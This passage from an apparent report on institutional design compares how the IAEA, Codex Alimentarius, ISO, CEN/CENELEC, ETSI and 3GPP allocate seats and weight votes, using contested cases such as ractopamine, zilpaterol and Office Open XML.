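Unlike ICAO's, the IAEA's target rises with its membership. In August 2007, 47 states had accepted the amendment and 96 were needed, a gap of 49. Nineteen years later the gap is 51, and the target will rise to 122 when Timor-Leste completes its entry. Even if the target had been fixed at 86, two-thirds of the 128 states in the Board's 1999 tables, the amendment would still be sixteen acceptances short.

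The United States, Russia, China, India and Australia have not accepted the amendment. The United States is also the treaty's depositary, so other governments send their acceptances to Washington. In 2019 it defended the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board, although it had not accepted the amendment.

Mayhew concludes that developing countries have generally pressed for expansion and developed countries have resisted or delayed it. That describes the negotiations better than the ratifications. France, Germany, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom had all accepted by the end of 2001. Only two of the five states that began the campaign in 1977, Libya and Pakistan, have accepted. About forty of the seventy acceptances are European and ten are African.

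The likely reason is that the amendment offers most states too little for many legislatures to hurry to approve it. If members took equal turns, the 168 that now lack a designated seat would each serve one two-year term every fifteen years. Under the amendment, 163 members would share 25 elected seats, and each would serve one term every thirteen years. The amendment would also raise the designated members' share of the Board from 37 to 42 per cent, although the campaign for it began with the grievances of elected members. Most of the five new designated seats would, however, go to areas that have complained, including Africa and Latin America.

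### Why incumbents and regional groups resist

Just over a third of the IAEA's Board can block a budget, and in 1985 Belgium said that no reform had any chance unless it preserved this "blocking third". In 1977 the designated members held 12 of the 34 seats, exactly enough to block if everyone voted. That year's proposal would have left them with 12 of 39 seats, fewer than the 14 needed to block. The version that won approval, the 1999 amendment, gives them 18 of 43 seats, more than the 15 needed.

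Regional groups watch their relative share just as closely. In 1961 Argentina opposed the first enlargement because it did too little for Latin America. In 1977 the Board's Chairman reported a fear that satisfying Africa and the Middle East would prompt every other area to make its own claim. Nigeria suggested in 1982 that members should redistribute the existing seats instead of adding new ones, but members that would lose seats can vote against redistribution. The Chairman's 1997 package left no area with fewer seats. Winning consent this way enlarges the council each time, which gives opponents a different reason to object.

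### Does a larger council decide less well?

The United States made that argument most fully in a paper it circulated in 1987 opposing a Board of 44. It predicted that the chair would struggle to consult so many governors, that consensus would be harder to reach, and that members would fall back on bargaining between blocs. Meetings would cost more and be harder to schedule. The Board might also shift from an executive to a second legislature, weakening the General Conference. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden answered that a larger Board would be more transparent, bring in medium-sized states and ease the pressure on the chair, because fewer governments would be aggrieved at being left out.

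The American argument has some merit. A council of 35 contains 595 possible pairs of members and one of 44 contains 946, so the scope for side deals and misunderstandings grows faster than the council. But governors rarely negotiate individually, because area groups agree positions first, and the number of groups stays the same. The Board had also grown by about a third in 1973, and in Mayhew's account the opponents of further growth did not point to any decisions that had suffered as a result. ICAO's 40-member Council, which does adopt technical rules, will offer a better test of the argument, though it has only just reached that size.

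When seats don't keep pace with membership, a smaller share of members sits on the Board. Egypt pointed out in 1983 that the Board had seated 23 of 60 members in 1957 and 34 of 103 in 1973. It now seats 35 of 181. Keeping the 1973 proportion would take a Board of 60, which few people would call an executive body. The share of members on a council eventually has to fall as an organization grows, and the dispute is over how far it should fall.

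### What makes a formula more flexible

The IAEA Board applies some of the Statute's criteria afresh every year. Under one of them, "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", it designated Brazil in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973 without any change to the text. The clause for uranium producers, by contrast, named four countries, so only an amendment could remove them. But flexible criteria are vague. A working group in 1988 tried six ways of apportioning seats, including by population, nuclear capacity and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. The expert group that followed drew up dozens of indicators, from the number of reactors to patents filed, and put question marks against two of the most political: payments to the agency and non-proliferation commitments.

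In the early 1980s Spain proposed a formula that would adjust itself. The number of seats would depend on the size of the membership, and designation would follow nuclear generating capacity, which is public information. Developing countries largely ignored the proposal and kept pressing for their own seats. The formula would have avoided much of the later dispute over seats, although a council that grows automatically will eventually be too large.

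Floating seats let several areas share a place as their needs change, but a small or unpopular area can lose every time unless the text guarantees it a turn, as the experience of 1957 to 1962 shows. A review clause is weaker still. The IAEA Statute put a general review on the agenda of the Conference's fifth session and allowed later proposals for one, but any resulting amendment would have to meet the same two-thirds requirement.

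Some adjustments need no amendment. In 1988 the IAEA's Board opened two of its committees to states without a Board seat, the only concrete result of that year's talks. ICAO has more flexibility because its Assembly sets the number of seats in each category at every election. It could therefore move the seat Russia failed to win to the regional category within days, while adding four seats by amendment took a decade. But a simple majority that can move seats so easily can also move them against a state it dislikes, which gives a major power good reason to want the numbers in the treaty.

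## One member, one vote: Codex Alimentarius and ISO

Codex and ISO avoid most disputes over council seats because no council adopts their standards. Every member of the Codex Commission has one vote on a food standard, and every full member of ISO has one vote on a draft international standard. Codex can adopt a standard by a simple majority when it fails to reach consensus, while ISO requires a two-thirds majority and also limits the number of votes against.

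### Codex's eight steps

At Step 1 the Commission agrees to start work on a standard and gives it to a committee, such as the one on veterinary drug residues. The secretariat arranges a draft at Step 2. For residue limits, the figures come from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a panel of independent scientists. Members and observers comment at Step 3, and the committee revises the text at Step 4. At Step 5 the Commission decides whether to take the draft forward. If it does, members comment again at Step 6, the committee makes its last changes at Step 7, and the Commission adopts the standard at Step 8.

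When nobody objects, the Codex Alimentarius Commission often moves a text from Step 5 to Step 8 in one sitting. The chairperson, Steve Wearne, explained in a 2022 letter to members, *Conduct of discussions at CAC45*, that this shortcut combines three decisions: to adopt the text at Step 5, to skip Steps 6 and 7, and to adopt it at Step 8. If the committee in charge has not recommended the shortcut, the Commission can take it only by setting aside its own procedure, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

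Under its rules of procedure, the Commission must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote on a standard only when those efforts have failed. A simple majority of the votes cast then decides, and abstentions do not count as votes.

The European Union has been a member of Codex alongside its member states since 2003. On matters that EU law reserves to the Union, which include most food safety rules, the EU votes instead of its member states and casts one vote for each of them that is present. On other matters, only the states vote. The EU's membership in Codex therefore adds no votes to Europe's total, but it prevents the states from voting differently from one another on Union matters.

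### Hormones and mineral water

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (1995) met in Rome in July 1995, six months after the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened and began to use Codex standards as a benchmark in trade disputes. As a result, limits that governments could once ignore now mattered to exporters. Proposed limits for five growth hormones used in beef cattle had reached Step 8. One group of countries wanted to adopt them immediately, based on the existing scientific evidence. The EU's members wanted to wait for a European Community conference on the subject later that year.

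Spain, speaking for the EU's members, asked for a roll-call vote to adjourn the debate and lost by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot. A majority agreed, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community, then only an observer, complained that the secret ballot contradicted the Commission's promise of more transparency and warned that it might reconsider its participation in Codex. The Codex Alimentarius Commission recorded that the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain immediately distanced themselves from the warning, and the United Kingdom from the whole statement.

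The EU did not change its law. In October of that year, a British minister told Parliament that Europe had banned hormonal growth promoters since 1988, including in imported meat (Hansard (1995)). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO the following year, and the EU kept it throughout the long dispute.

At the same 1995 session the EU's members tried again to adjourn, this time over limits for bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that raises milk yields, and won by 33 to 31, with 6 abstentions. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had voted against adjourning on beef hormones and now voted in favour. Britain, Iraq and Kenya did the reverse. Governments did not vote in fixed blocs, and two or three of them could decide the result. In 1997 the Commission postponed the BST decision again, by 38 votes to 21, so that JECFA could look at new data. The limits were still at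 Step 8 in 2015, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

In 1997 European countries used the same simple-majority rule to pass a standard of their own. The draft on natural mineral water, which started as a European regional standard, banned antimicrobial treatment and transport in bulk. European countries said that water bottled at a protected source did not need treatment. Japan and others replied that conditions elsewhere made it necessary. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Consideration of Draft Standards and Related Texts* lists each country's vote, with 33 in favour, 31 against and 10 abstaining. All fifteen EU members voted in favour, and without them the standard would have lost by 18 to 31. The United States, which had been on the winning side over beef hormones, called it regrettable that the Commission had decided by voting. It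 also complained at that session when the Commission adopted guidelines on food import and export inspection by 46 votes to 16.

### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Draft limits for it stalled at Step 8 because the Commission could not reach consensus in 2010 or 2011. A 2011 proposal to put the limits to a vote failed, with 59 members in favour.

Ghana asked for a vote again in July 2012. Members agreed by 92 to 41 to vote in secret, by 68 to 64 to proceed to a vote on adoption, and by 69 to 67 to adopt the limits, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that seven members abstained. One member switching from yes to no would have produced a tie. The EU asked for the secret ballot this time. Secret ballots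 protect small countries from pressure by their trading partners, and each side has asked for one when it expected to benefit.

The American delegation thought the opposition was mainly about consumer concerns, not science. The EU disputed this, citing animal welfare and safety doubts that its own food safety authority had raised in 2009. The United States welcomed the result but said voting should remain a rare exception. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests.

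The EU and eight other countries entered reservations. That October, EU governments discussed how to respond. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft of their conclusions, argued that slim majorities undermine the credibility of Codex standards and backed keeping the European ban. It suggested dropping drafts early when consensus is clearly out of reach, and suspending those that reach Step 8 without it. Some delegations wanted to require a large majority for any adoption by vote. The draft also proposed seeking support from countries outside Europe well before a controversial item came up. The EU was therefore asking for a stricter voting rule while preparing to win more votes under the existing one. Ministers adopted a version of the conclusions on 22 October (3tres3 (2012)).

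### Zilpaterol

Zilpaterol, another growth promoter for cattle, had a similar history. In 2012 the EU objected even to putting it on JECFA's list for evaluation, saying the work would be wasted because the EU would block consensus whatever the scientists found. The United States answered that nobody should judge a substance before its risk assessment. FAO's lawyer advised that Codex had always listed drugs that met its criteria, and the Commission listed zilpaterol.

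JECFA proposed limits for muscle, liver and kidney. The residue committee could not agree on them and, because it was meeting online, could not vote. The draft was therefore still at Step 4 when it reached the Commission in November 2022. Wearne announced in advance a series of votes covering every outcome he had heard members ask for, except a single vote at Step 5/8.

The Commission approved Step 5 with 87 votes, according to Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China*. Supporters then tried to suspend the normal procedure and go directly to Step 8. That required a two-thirds majority, or 87 votes, and they got 84. Those figures imply that about 130 members voted and 46 were against, including the EU's 27. Britain, South Korea and Qatar abstained. Leprêtre (2022), a food regulation specialist who reported on the session, called the outcome a draw. The draft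 went to Step 6 for another year of comments but stayed with the Commission instead of returning to the committee (University of Reading, 2022).

Wearne and his vice-chairs consulted almost 90 members before the next session and heard mostly the same arguments. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated* (2023) lists the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe among the supporters in 2022, and the EU, Britain, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China among the opponents. Supporters said that JECFA had found no safety problem and that one country's ban on growth promoters was no reason to deny others a limit. Some developing countries that prohibit the drug wanted a limit so that they could check imported meat. Hardly anyone disputed JECFA's science by then, though Thailand pointed out that people in some countries eat organs that the assessment had not covered.

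At the 2023 session Britain proposed a footnote under which countries would trade meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. Some members thought this might secure consensus, but others said it would create second-class standards, and the FAO and WHO legal offices advised against such notes. The Commission then voted by a show of hands. Leprêtre (2024) reports 86 votes to 51 for moving the residue limits to Step 8 and 88 to 49 for adopting them, with 11 abstentions each time. The EU cast 26 votes because only 26 of its members were present.

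The EU repeated that it would not import meat from animals given growth promoters. British law also prohibits zilpaterol, and Britain used a 1995 provision that lets a member "abstain from acceptance", which means declining to apply a standard without preventing its adoption. EU members had opposed that provision when the Codex Commission approved it. China said that the vote had undermined the principle of consensus and was the second such failure it had witnessed (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). Russia regretted the lack of consensus. Jukes noted that the decision closes the debate unless new data appear (*Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2023).

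### Adoption without a vote

Codex settles nearly everything else by consensus, which can hide much disagreement. In 2022 more than fifty countries, including almost all the African ones, entered reservations about a limit for aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. The draft allowed 15 parts per billion in young children's food supplied as aid, compared with 10 in products for general sale. JECFA's secretariat said both levels were safe, and a stricter one might have reduced the supply of aid. The Commission adopted the draft without a vote. At the same session, fewer than fifty votes against zilpaterol were enough to stop the shortcut.

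Whether a disputed text passes by consensus depends partly on what the objectors do. A member can enter a reservation, which records its disagreement but lets the text through, or it can sustain its objection, which leaves the chair to choose between delay and a vote. Delegations with more staff and legal advice can probably keep objecting more easily, so consensus may be less equal in practice than the one-member-one-vote rule it replaces.

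The Commission has apparently not voted on a food standard since zilpaterol. It met from 10 to 14 November 2025 (FAO, 2025) and agreed that South Korea would host its committee on processed fruit and vegetables. It met again in July 2026, and Keller and Heckman's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* reports that it adopted all the standards unchanged, some with reservations. Madagascar, supported by Cameroon, disliked parts of the vanilla standard, as did the United States for different reasons. The EU objected to keeping certain mineral oils on a list of permitted previous cargoes for edible oil ships. The only formal vote was a secret ballot in which Spain beat South Korea to host the fish committee.

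Equal votes help only the members that attend. In July 2026, 119 of the 188 Codex countries took part, so more than a third could not have voted on a standard if one had been put to a vote.

### ISO's two tests

Technical committees write ISO standards. National bodies can join a committee as participating members, which must vote and contribute to the work, or as observing members, which mainly follow it. Once the committee agrees on a text, ISO sends it to all its full members as a draft international standard. Observing members can vote at this stage, and so can full members outside the committee.

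The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against.

Abstentions and negative votes without a technical reason do not count. The two-thirds test gives most weight to the bodies that worked on the text. The limit on negative votes prevents a committee from imposing a text that many outsiders reject.

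Codex's contested votes show how demanding this is. The table applies ISO's thresholds to them, treating every Codex voter as a participating member.

| Year | Codex text adopted | For | Against | Share in favour | Share against | Would it meet ISO's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Beef hormones | 33 | 29 | 53% | 47% | No |
| 1997 | Mineral water | 33 | 31 | 52% | 48% | No |
| 1997 | Inspection guidelines | 46 | 16 | 74% | 26% | No, by one vote against |
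| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 51% | 49% | No |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 64% | 36% | No |

Under ISO's rule, all five drafts would have failed or gone back for changes. But a higher threshold can also leave exporters who believe the science is on their side waiting decades for a decision, as happened with the BST limits.

### Office Open XML

ISO's rule faced its hardest test over Office Open XML, the format in which Microsoft Office has saved documents, spreadsheets and presentations since 2007. A rival, the OpenDocument Format, became an international standard in 2006 with the support of IBM and Sun Microsystems. Governments were starting to ask for open standards when they bought software, so Microsoft wanted the same status for its own format. Ecma International, an industry standards association in Geneva, adopted Office Open XML in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1, the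 joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for information technology, whose subcommittees now include one for AI. Ecma used a fast-track procedure, which skips the drafting stages and goes almost directly to a ballot of national bodies. The national bodies had five months to examine about 6,000 pages.

JTC 1 had 30 participating members before the ballot. In the weeks before it closed on 2 September 2007, another eleven national bodies became participating members: Cyprus, Ecuador, Ivory Coast, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. Nine of the eleven voted in favour.

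| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members for and against | 17 to 15 | 24 to 8 | |
| Share of these in favour | 53% | 75% | At least 66.7% |
| All national bodies for and against | 51 to 18 | 61 to 10 | |
| Share of all votes against | 26% | 14% | At most 25% |

The draft failed both tests in 2007, but the newcomers made the result closer. Without them, the participating members would have rejected the format by 14 votes to 8.

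Recruitment also took place inside national bodies. Sweden's standards institute lets companies join its committees and vote there. More than twenty firms, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the relevant committee shortly before it voted in favour. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support if they took part. The institute annulled the result on the ground that one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. IBM lobbied hard against approval, so national bodies in many countries faced pressure from two large firms at once.

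After the fast-track ballot failed, Ecma wrote a response to each of the roughly 3,500 comments that national bodies had sent in, many of them duplicates. About 120 delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle the changes. They had time to discuss only a fraction of the responses and dealt with most of the others in one written ballot, in which the majority of delegations abstained or refused to vote. National bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their original votes. Seven participating members changed their votes from no to yes: Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway and South Korea. Norway's standards body changed its vote against the wishes of most of its expert committee, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned.

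The late arrivals did not decide the final result, since the format would still have passed by about 16 votes to 6 if only the original thirty participating members had voted in March 2008. A more convincing criticism of the final round is that nobody had seen the finished text. The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, objecting among other things to how the Geneva meeting had handled the comments. None of the four appeals got enough support on the ISO and IEC technical boards to go forward, and the two organizations published the standard in November 2008.

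The subcommittee on document formats had also gained members, and its other ballots were valid only if at least half the participating members voted. Martin Bryan, who led one of its working groups, complained in December 2007 that several ballots had failed because two-thirds of the new members ignored their duty to vote.

JTC 1 has since replaced most of its separate rulebook with the one that ISO and IEC committees share. If a draft changes technically after the main ballot, the complete revised text now goes to a further ballot, which addresses the 2008 complaint. A participating member that is persistently inactive loses that status and must wait twelve months to regain it. These rules make casual membership less attractive, but neither stops a national body from signing up shortly before a vote that interests it.

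Codex is less exposed to this kind of recruitment because only states and the EU can join, and nearly all eligible states already have. A Codex campaign therefore has to persuade existing members or get them to attend. The EU tried this with its 2012 plan to gather support, and the United States did the same. After the 2023 session, American farm and food groups used NASDA's *Letter supporting the mission of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* to thank their government for its Codex strategy.

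### What a narrow win is worth

The 2012 vote on ractopamine did not open the largest closed markets. The EU and China kept their bans, and from early 2013 Russia turned away American meat without proof that it was free of the drug. Even in the United States, which had campaigned for the Codex limit, Tyson and the American subsidiary of Brazil's JBS complied with China's ban. In 2019 and 2020 they stopped taking pigs raised on ractopamine so that they could sell more pork to China.

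The limit was still useful to governments that wanted to allow the drug. Taiwan, which is not a member of Codex, was bitterly divided over American beef in 2012. Within weeks of the vote, its legislature opened the way to imports with ractopamine residues, and its health department then set the same limit for beef as Codex. A narrow majority can therefore help a government that is undecided or needs an outside authority to cite at home, but it does little to move one that has already refused.

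Office Open XML spread despite the dispute because hundreds of millions of people used Microsoft's software and saved files in its default format. Only Microsoft had to apply the standard for it to matter. Residue limits, by contrast, open a market only when the importing government accepts them, and the governments that voted no often controlled the markets exporters wanted.

The affair hurt ISO mainly by damaging its reputation. In August 2008 public IT agencies from Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Paraguay, South Africa and Venezuela declared that they would no longer assume that an ISO and IEC standard was suitable for government use. Britain's national body had helped approve Microsoft's format, but in 2014 the British government chose the rival OpenDocument for sharing editable documents.

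### Counting Europe

American firms and officials have complained for decades that Europe has too many votes in ISO. The American National Standards Institute casts one vote for the United States, while the national body of each of the 27 EU countries has its own vote. These European bodies also belong to CEN, a European standards organization. Under a 1991 agreement, ISO and CEN can develop a text together and vote on it in parallel. The American critics suspect that the Europeans have often settled their position before the rest of the world sees a draft.

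The European bodies reply that each has its own industry, experts and committees, and may vote as it likes in ISO. They add that they adopt ISO standards at home, while the United States often keeps its own. The September 2007 ballot on Office Open XML supports their claim to vote independently. Of the 14 participating members from EU countries, three voted yes, five voted no and six abstained.

The complaint has more force in Codex. European food law applies across the Union, so the EU's 26 votes on zilpaterol in 2023, more than half of the opposition, reflected a single decision. With only one EU vote in 2022, supporters of the shortcut would have had about 84 of 104 votes, well above two-thirds. Britain could still break with its EU partners over BST in 1995, but it can do so now only because it has left the Union.

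The EU responds that its member states are full members of Codex in their own right, and that it only casts votes they already had. Other regions also coordinate, as when thirty Latin American and Caribbean countries submitted a joint statement after the zilpaterol vote. The American argument also has implications that the United States might not like. If 27 votes are too many for about 450 million Europeans, then one vote is too few for 340 million Americans, and India, with one vote for more than 1.4 billion people, has a stronger claim to additional votes than either the EU or the United States.

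## Votes weighted by population or turnover

If India has a claim to more votes than Malta, a body can meet that claim by weighting votes. The right measure depends on what the designers want votes to reflect. Population reflects how many people will live with a rule, and turnover or investment reflects how much money is at stake. Other measures reflect who can carry out a rule. This is why fleet tonnage counts when shipping states object to an amendment, and why an AI body might count computing power.

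Weighting votes by population can give very different results from weighting them by turnover. Finland has 5.6 million people, less than 1 per cent of the population covered by Europe's general standards body, but it is home to one of the world's largest makers of mobile-network equipment. Its vote on a mobile standard would therefore carry much more weight if votes were based on turnover.

### Weight and voting power

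A member's weight is the number of votes it holds. Its voting power is how often those votes decide the outcome, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a body has three members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and needs 51 to adopt a rule. The member with 50 votes can win with either of the others, and they cannot win without it, so the members with 49 votes and 1 vote have equal voting power.

| Members in favour | Votes | Members whose withdrawal would defeat the rule |
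|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the member with 50 |

The last column lists five decisive positions. The largest member has three of them and the others have one each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. This measure is called the Banzhaf index after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in 1965 to attack weighted voting in local government. The member with 1 vote has as much power as the member with 49, because either can give the largest member enough votes to win. If the threshold rises to 52, the smallest member can no longer do this, so its power falls to zero and the other two have half each.

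Weighted voting can leave a member with no influence on the result. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes. Because the other members all had an even number of votes, their total could never be 11, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result under that rule.

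The index treats every combination of members as equally likely. Real members have habitual allies, so a state that always votes with its neighbours may decide fewer votes than its index suggests. But the index shows what the rules make possible before anyone takes a position, which is useful while a treaty is still in draft.

### The square-root rule

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose argued that a country's voting power should grow with the square root of its population. He imagined each country's citizens voting on a question and its delegate then following the national majority. A citizen's vote affects the delegate's only if everyone else in the country splits evenly. If N citizens each vote yes or no independently, as if by tossing a coin, the chance of such a split is roughly √(2/(πN)). This chance shrinks with the square root of the population, and the extra voting power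 makes up for it.

Germany has about 145 times as many people as Malta, so Penrose's square-root rule gives it about 12 times Malta's voting power. A German and a Maltese citizen then have about equal influence. With equal votes for the two countries, the Maltese citizen would have about 12 times as much influence as the German, and if Germany had 145 times Malta's power, the German would have about 12 times as much as the Maltese.

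The square-root rule's main weakness is its assumption that citizens vote independently, as if tossing coins. People in one country share newspapers, parties and economic interests, so their votes move together and large electorates split evenly less often than the formula predicts. If the share in favour is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance of an even split among N voters is about 1/N, and power in proportion to population becomes fair. The rule also fits standards bodies poorly because citizens do not vote on technical standards. A committee drawn mostly from industry settles the national position.

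Poland campaigned for votes weighted by the square root of population when EU governments renegotiated their voting rules in 2007. The EU instead chose a double majority, which requires the support of at least 55 per cent of states representing at least 65 per cent of the population.

### CEN and CENELEC

CEN writes European standards for general industry and CENELEC writes them for electrical goods. Each has 34 national members, one per country, including five from outside the European Economic Area (EEA): Britain, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and Türkiye. The EEA consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

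CEN and CENELEC members have a stronger reason to care about vote weights than members of ISO or Codex. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a member must normally adopt an approved European Standard as an identical national standard within about six months and withdraw any conflicting national standard, even if it voted against the European one. A large country would be reluctant to accept that obligation if a group of much smaller countries could impose it.

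A draft goes out for twelve weeks of public comment, with a vote attached, and then usually to a final vote of eight weeks. The two bodies count votes differently:

- In CEN, at least 55 per cent of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries voting.
- In CENELEC, more than half of the members voting must be in favour, and they must hold at least 71 per cent of the weighted votes cast.

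Abstentions do not count in either. CENELEC's weights for EU countries are the ones the EU Council used until 2014, which came out of hard bargaining at the Nice summit in 2000. They are fairly close to weights proportional to the square root of population, except that Poland and Spain got much more. The table compares them with those square-root weights, scaled so that Germany has 29, and with the national votes in ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body.

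| Country | Population in millions, 2024 | Share of CEN population | CENELEC votes | ETSI national votes | Square-root votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 85.5 | 13.6% | 29 | 12 | 29 |
| Germany | 83.5 | 13.3% | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Poland | 36.6 | 5.8% | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 18.0 | 2.9% | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Denmark | 6.0 | 1.0% | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Malta | 0.6 | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Türkiye has as many votes as Germany in one body and fewer than half as many in the other. No single formula would produce both numbers. Fixed weights are the result of a negotiation and do not change with population. CEN bases its weights on current World Bank population figures, so they change without a new negotiation.

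CEN's double majority stops either the large countries or the small ones from winning alone. If every member votes, at least 19 must be in favour. The six largest countries have 66 per cent of the population, enough to pass the population test, but they still need 13 others to vote with them. The other 28 members can't pass the population test on their own because they have only 34 per cent of the population.

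If a draft fails, both bodies count again using only the EEA members. Suppose Germany, Britain and Türkiye vote against a draft and the other 31 members vote for it. In CEN the draft fails the first count because its supporters have only 62 per cent of the population. In the second count only Germany opposes the draft, and it passes because its supporters have 82 per cent of the population. Germany must apply it, but Britain and Türkiye need not, because a standard that passes only the second count binds just the EEA members and any others that voted in favour. In CENELEC the same draft would pass on the first count with 79 per cent of the weighted votes, and all 34 members would have to apply it.

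### ETSI

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, lets firms, universities, associations and government departments join directly. It weights their votes in many of its decisions. Under its current directives (ETSI, 2026), each firm is placed in a class based on its worldwide turnover from electronic communications, and the class determines its annual contribution and number of votes.

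| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| Small firms, universities, public research bodies and associations, which pay a flat fee | 3 |
| Other firms with turnover up to €135 million | 4 |
| €701 million to €1.35 billion | 10 |
| €2.0 to €3.5 billion | 16 |
| €5.0 to €8.0 billion | 24 |
| Above €8.0 billion | 29 |

The table leaves out five intermediate classes. Government departments get 3 to 29 votes, depending on their country's GDP, so a large equipment maker has as many votes as the German government.

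Votes in ETSI rise much more slowly than turnover. A firm with sales of €10 billion has 100 times the turnover of one with €100 million, but about seven times the votes, and turnover above €8 billion adds no more. If several subsidiaries of the same company vote, only the last vote counts.

A proposal needs 71 per cent of the weighted votes cast, which makes it hard for a group of firms to pass a proposal and easy for opponents to block one. If ten firms with 29 votes each support a text, 40 associations with 3 votes each can block it. Similarly, five of those firms can block a text that 118 associations support.

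Turnover votes decide the documents called ETSI Standards and ETSI Guides, among other matters. National standards organizations adopt European Standards, using the weights in the earlier table and again a threshold of 71 per cent. National delegations also vote on changes to the rules, including the turnover scale, so the largest firms cannot vote themselves more weight, though they help form their delegations' positions.

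### 3GPP

3GPP writes the specifications for 4G and 5G networks. It is a partnership of seven standards organizations, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. A firm takes part by joining one of the seven, and each firm that has earned voting rights by attending meetings has one vote, whatever its size. Approval again takes 71 per cent of the votes cast.

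This resembles the equal voting of Codex, except that a corporation's subsidiaries can each join separately, so a group that registered ten affiliates could cast ten votes. In February 2024 the partnership limited each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with at most 8 through any one of the seven partner organizations, and the limits remain in its working procedures (3GPP, 2026). In a ballot of 100 votes, 30 against are enough to block a proposal. A group with enough affiliates could once have done this alone, but now it needs votes from other groups.

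Equal votes per affiliate therefore act as a weighting from 1 to 16, based on how many memberships and delegations a company will pay for. ETSI weights votes more openly, and a firm can't move up its scale by setting up subsidiaries. The 3GPP cap also depends on members declaring which group they belong to. A firm that declares nothing counts as its own group, although other members can see the declarations and the partnership's coordination group oversees them.

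Formal votes are the exception. When a small minority holds out against a clear majority, the chair can declare a "working agreement", and work continues on that basis. Anyone who objects can force a vote at a later meeting, where the agreement needs 71 per cent to stand. Voting in the coordination group is simpler because each of the seven partner organizations has one vote. Five votes make 71.4 per cent, which just meets the threshold.

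### Regulation 2022/2480

The European Commission can ask CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a standard in support of an EU law, and a product that follows the standard can then be presumed to comply with that law. Whoever controls the standard therefore influences what the law requires in practice.

In its standardization strategy of February 2022, the European Commission complained that some multinational companies, particularly at ETSI, had acquired more votes than the bodies representing the full range of interested parties. Under ETSI's rules, any firm established in a European country can be a full member, including the local subsidiary of an American or Chinese group. Because ETSI's voting scale uses worldwide turnover, a foreign group's sales in its home country add to its votes.

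The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* passed in December 2022 and has applied since 9 July 2023. For standards that the Commission requests, only national standardization bodies may decide whether to accept the request, whether to take on the work items it requires, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. The Commission may send requests only to organizations that comply. The preamble argues that national bodies are best placed to protect the EU's interests and values. It does not name foreign firms or point to any standard they had distorted, so the case for the regulation rested more on what the voting rules allowed than on documented abuse.

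ETSI set up a separate decision-making group for the EEA's national standardisation bodies, and the *Terms of Reference of the National Standardisation Bodies Group* sets out its powers. The group now has 25 days to vote on whether ETSI accepts a request. Firms still sit on the committees that write the standards.

Agence Europe (2022) reported that the regulation would also stop national bodies from outside the EEA from hindering work on these standards. According to CEN-CENELEC (2023), the two organizations' technical boards agreed unanimously on how to apply the change. The organizations now always count votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for the EEA members. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, a standard passes if the EEA count is positive and the full count is not. If only the full count is positive, the technical committee and then the technical board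 try to reach agreement, and if they fail, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

That second case can easily arise. If Germany, France and Austria opposed a draft in CEN and every other member supported it, the supporters would have 74 per cent of the total population but just under 65 per cent of the EEA's. The first count would decide the vote on an ordinary standard, and the three countries would have to comply, but they could probably block a requested one.

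Foreign firms still have some influence over the final vote, because each national body forms its position in its own committees. In Sweden in 2007, for example, a company's partners filled such a committee shortly before its vote on Office Open XML. A firm that wants to sway a European Standard this way has to fill committees in several countries, which is harder and more visible than casting 29 votes in one place.

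### INTELSAT

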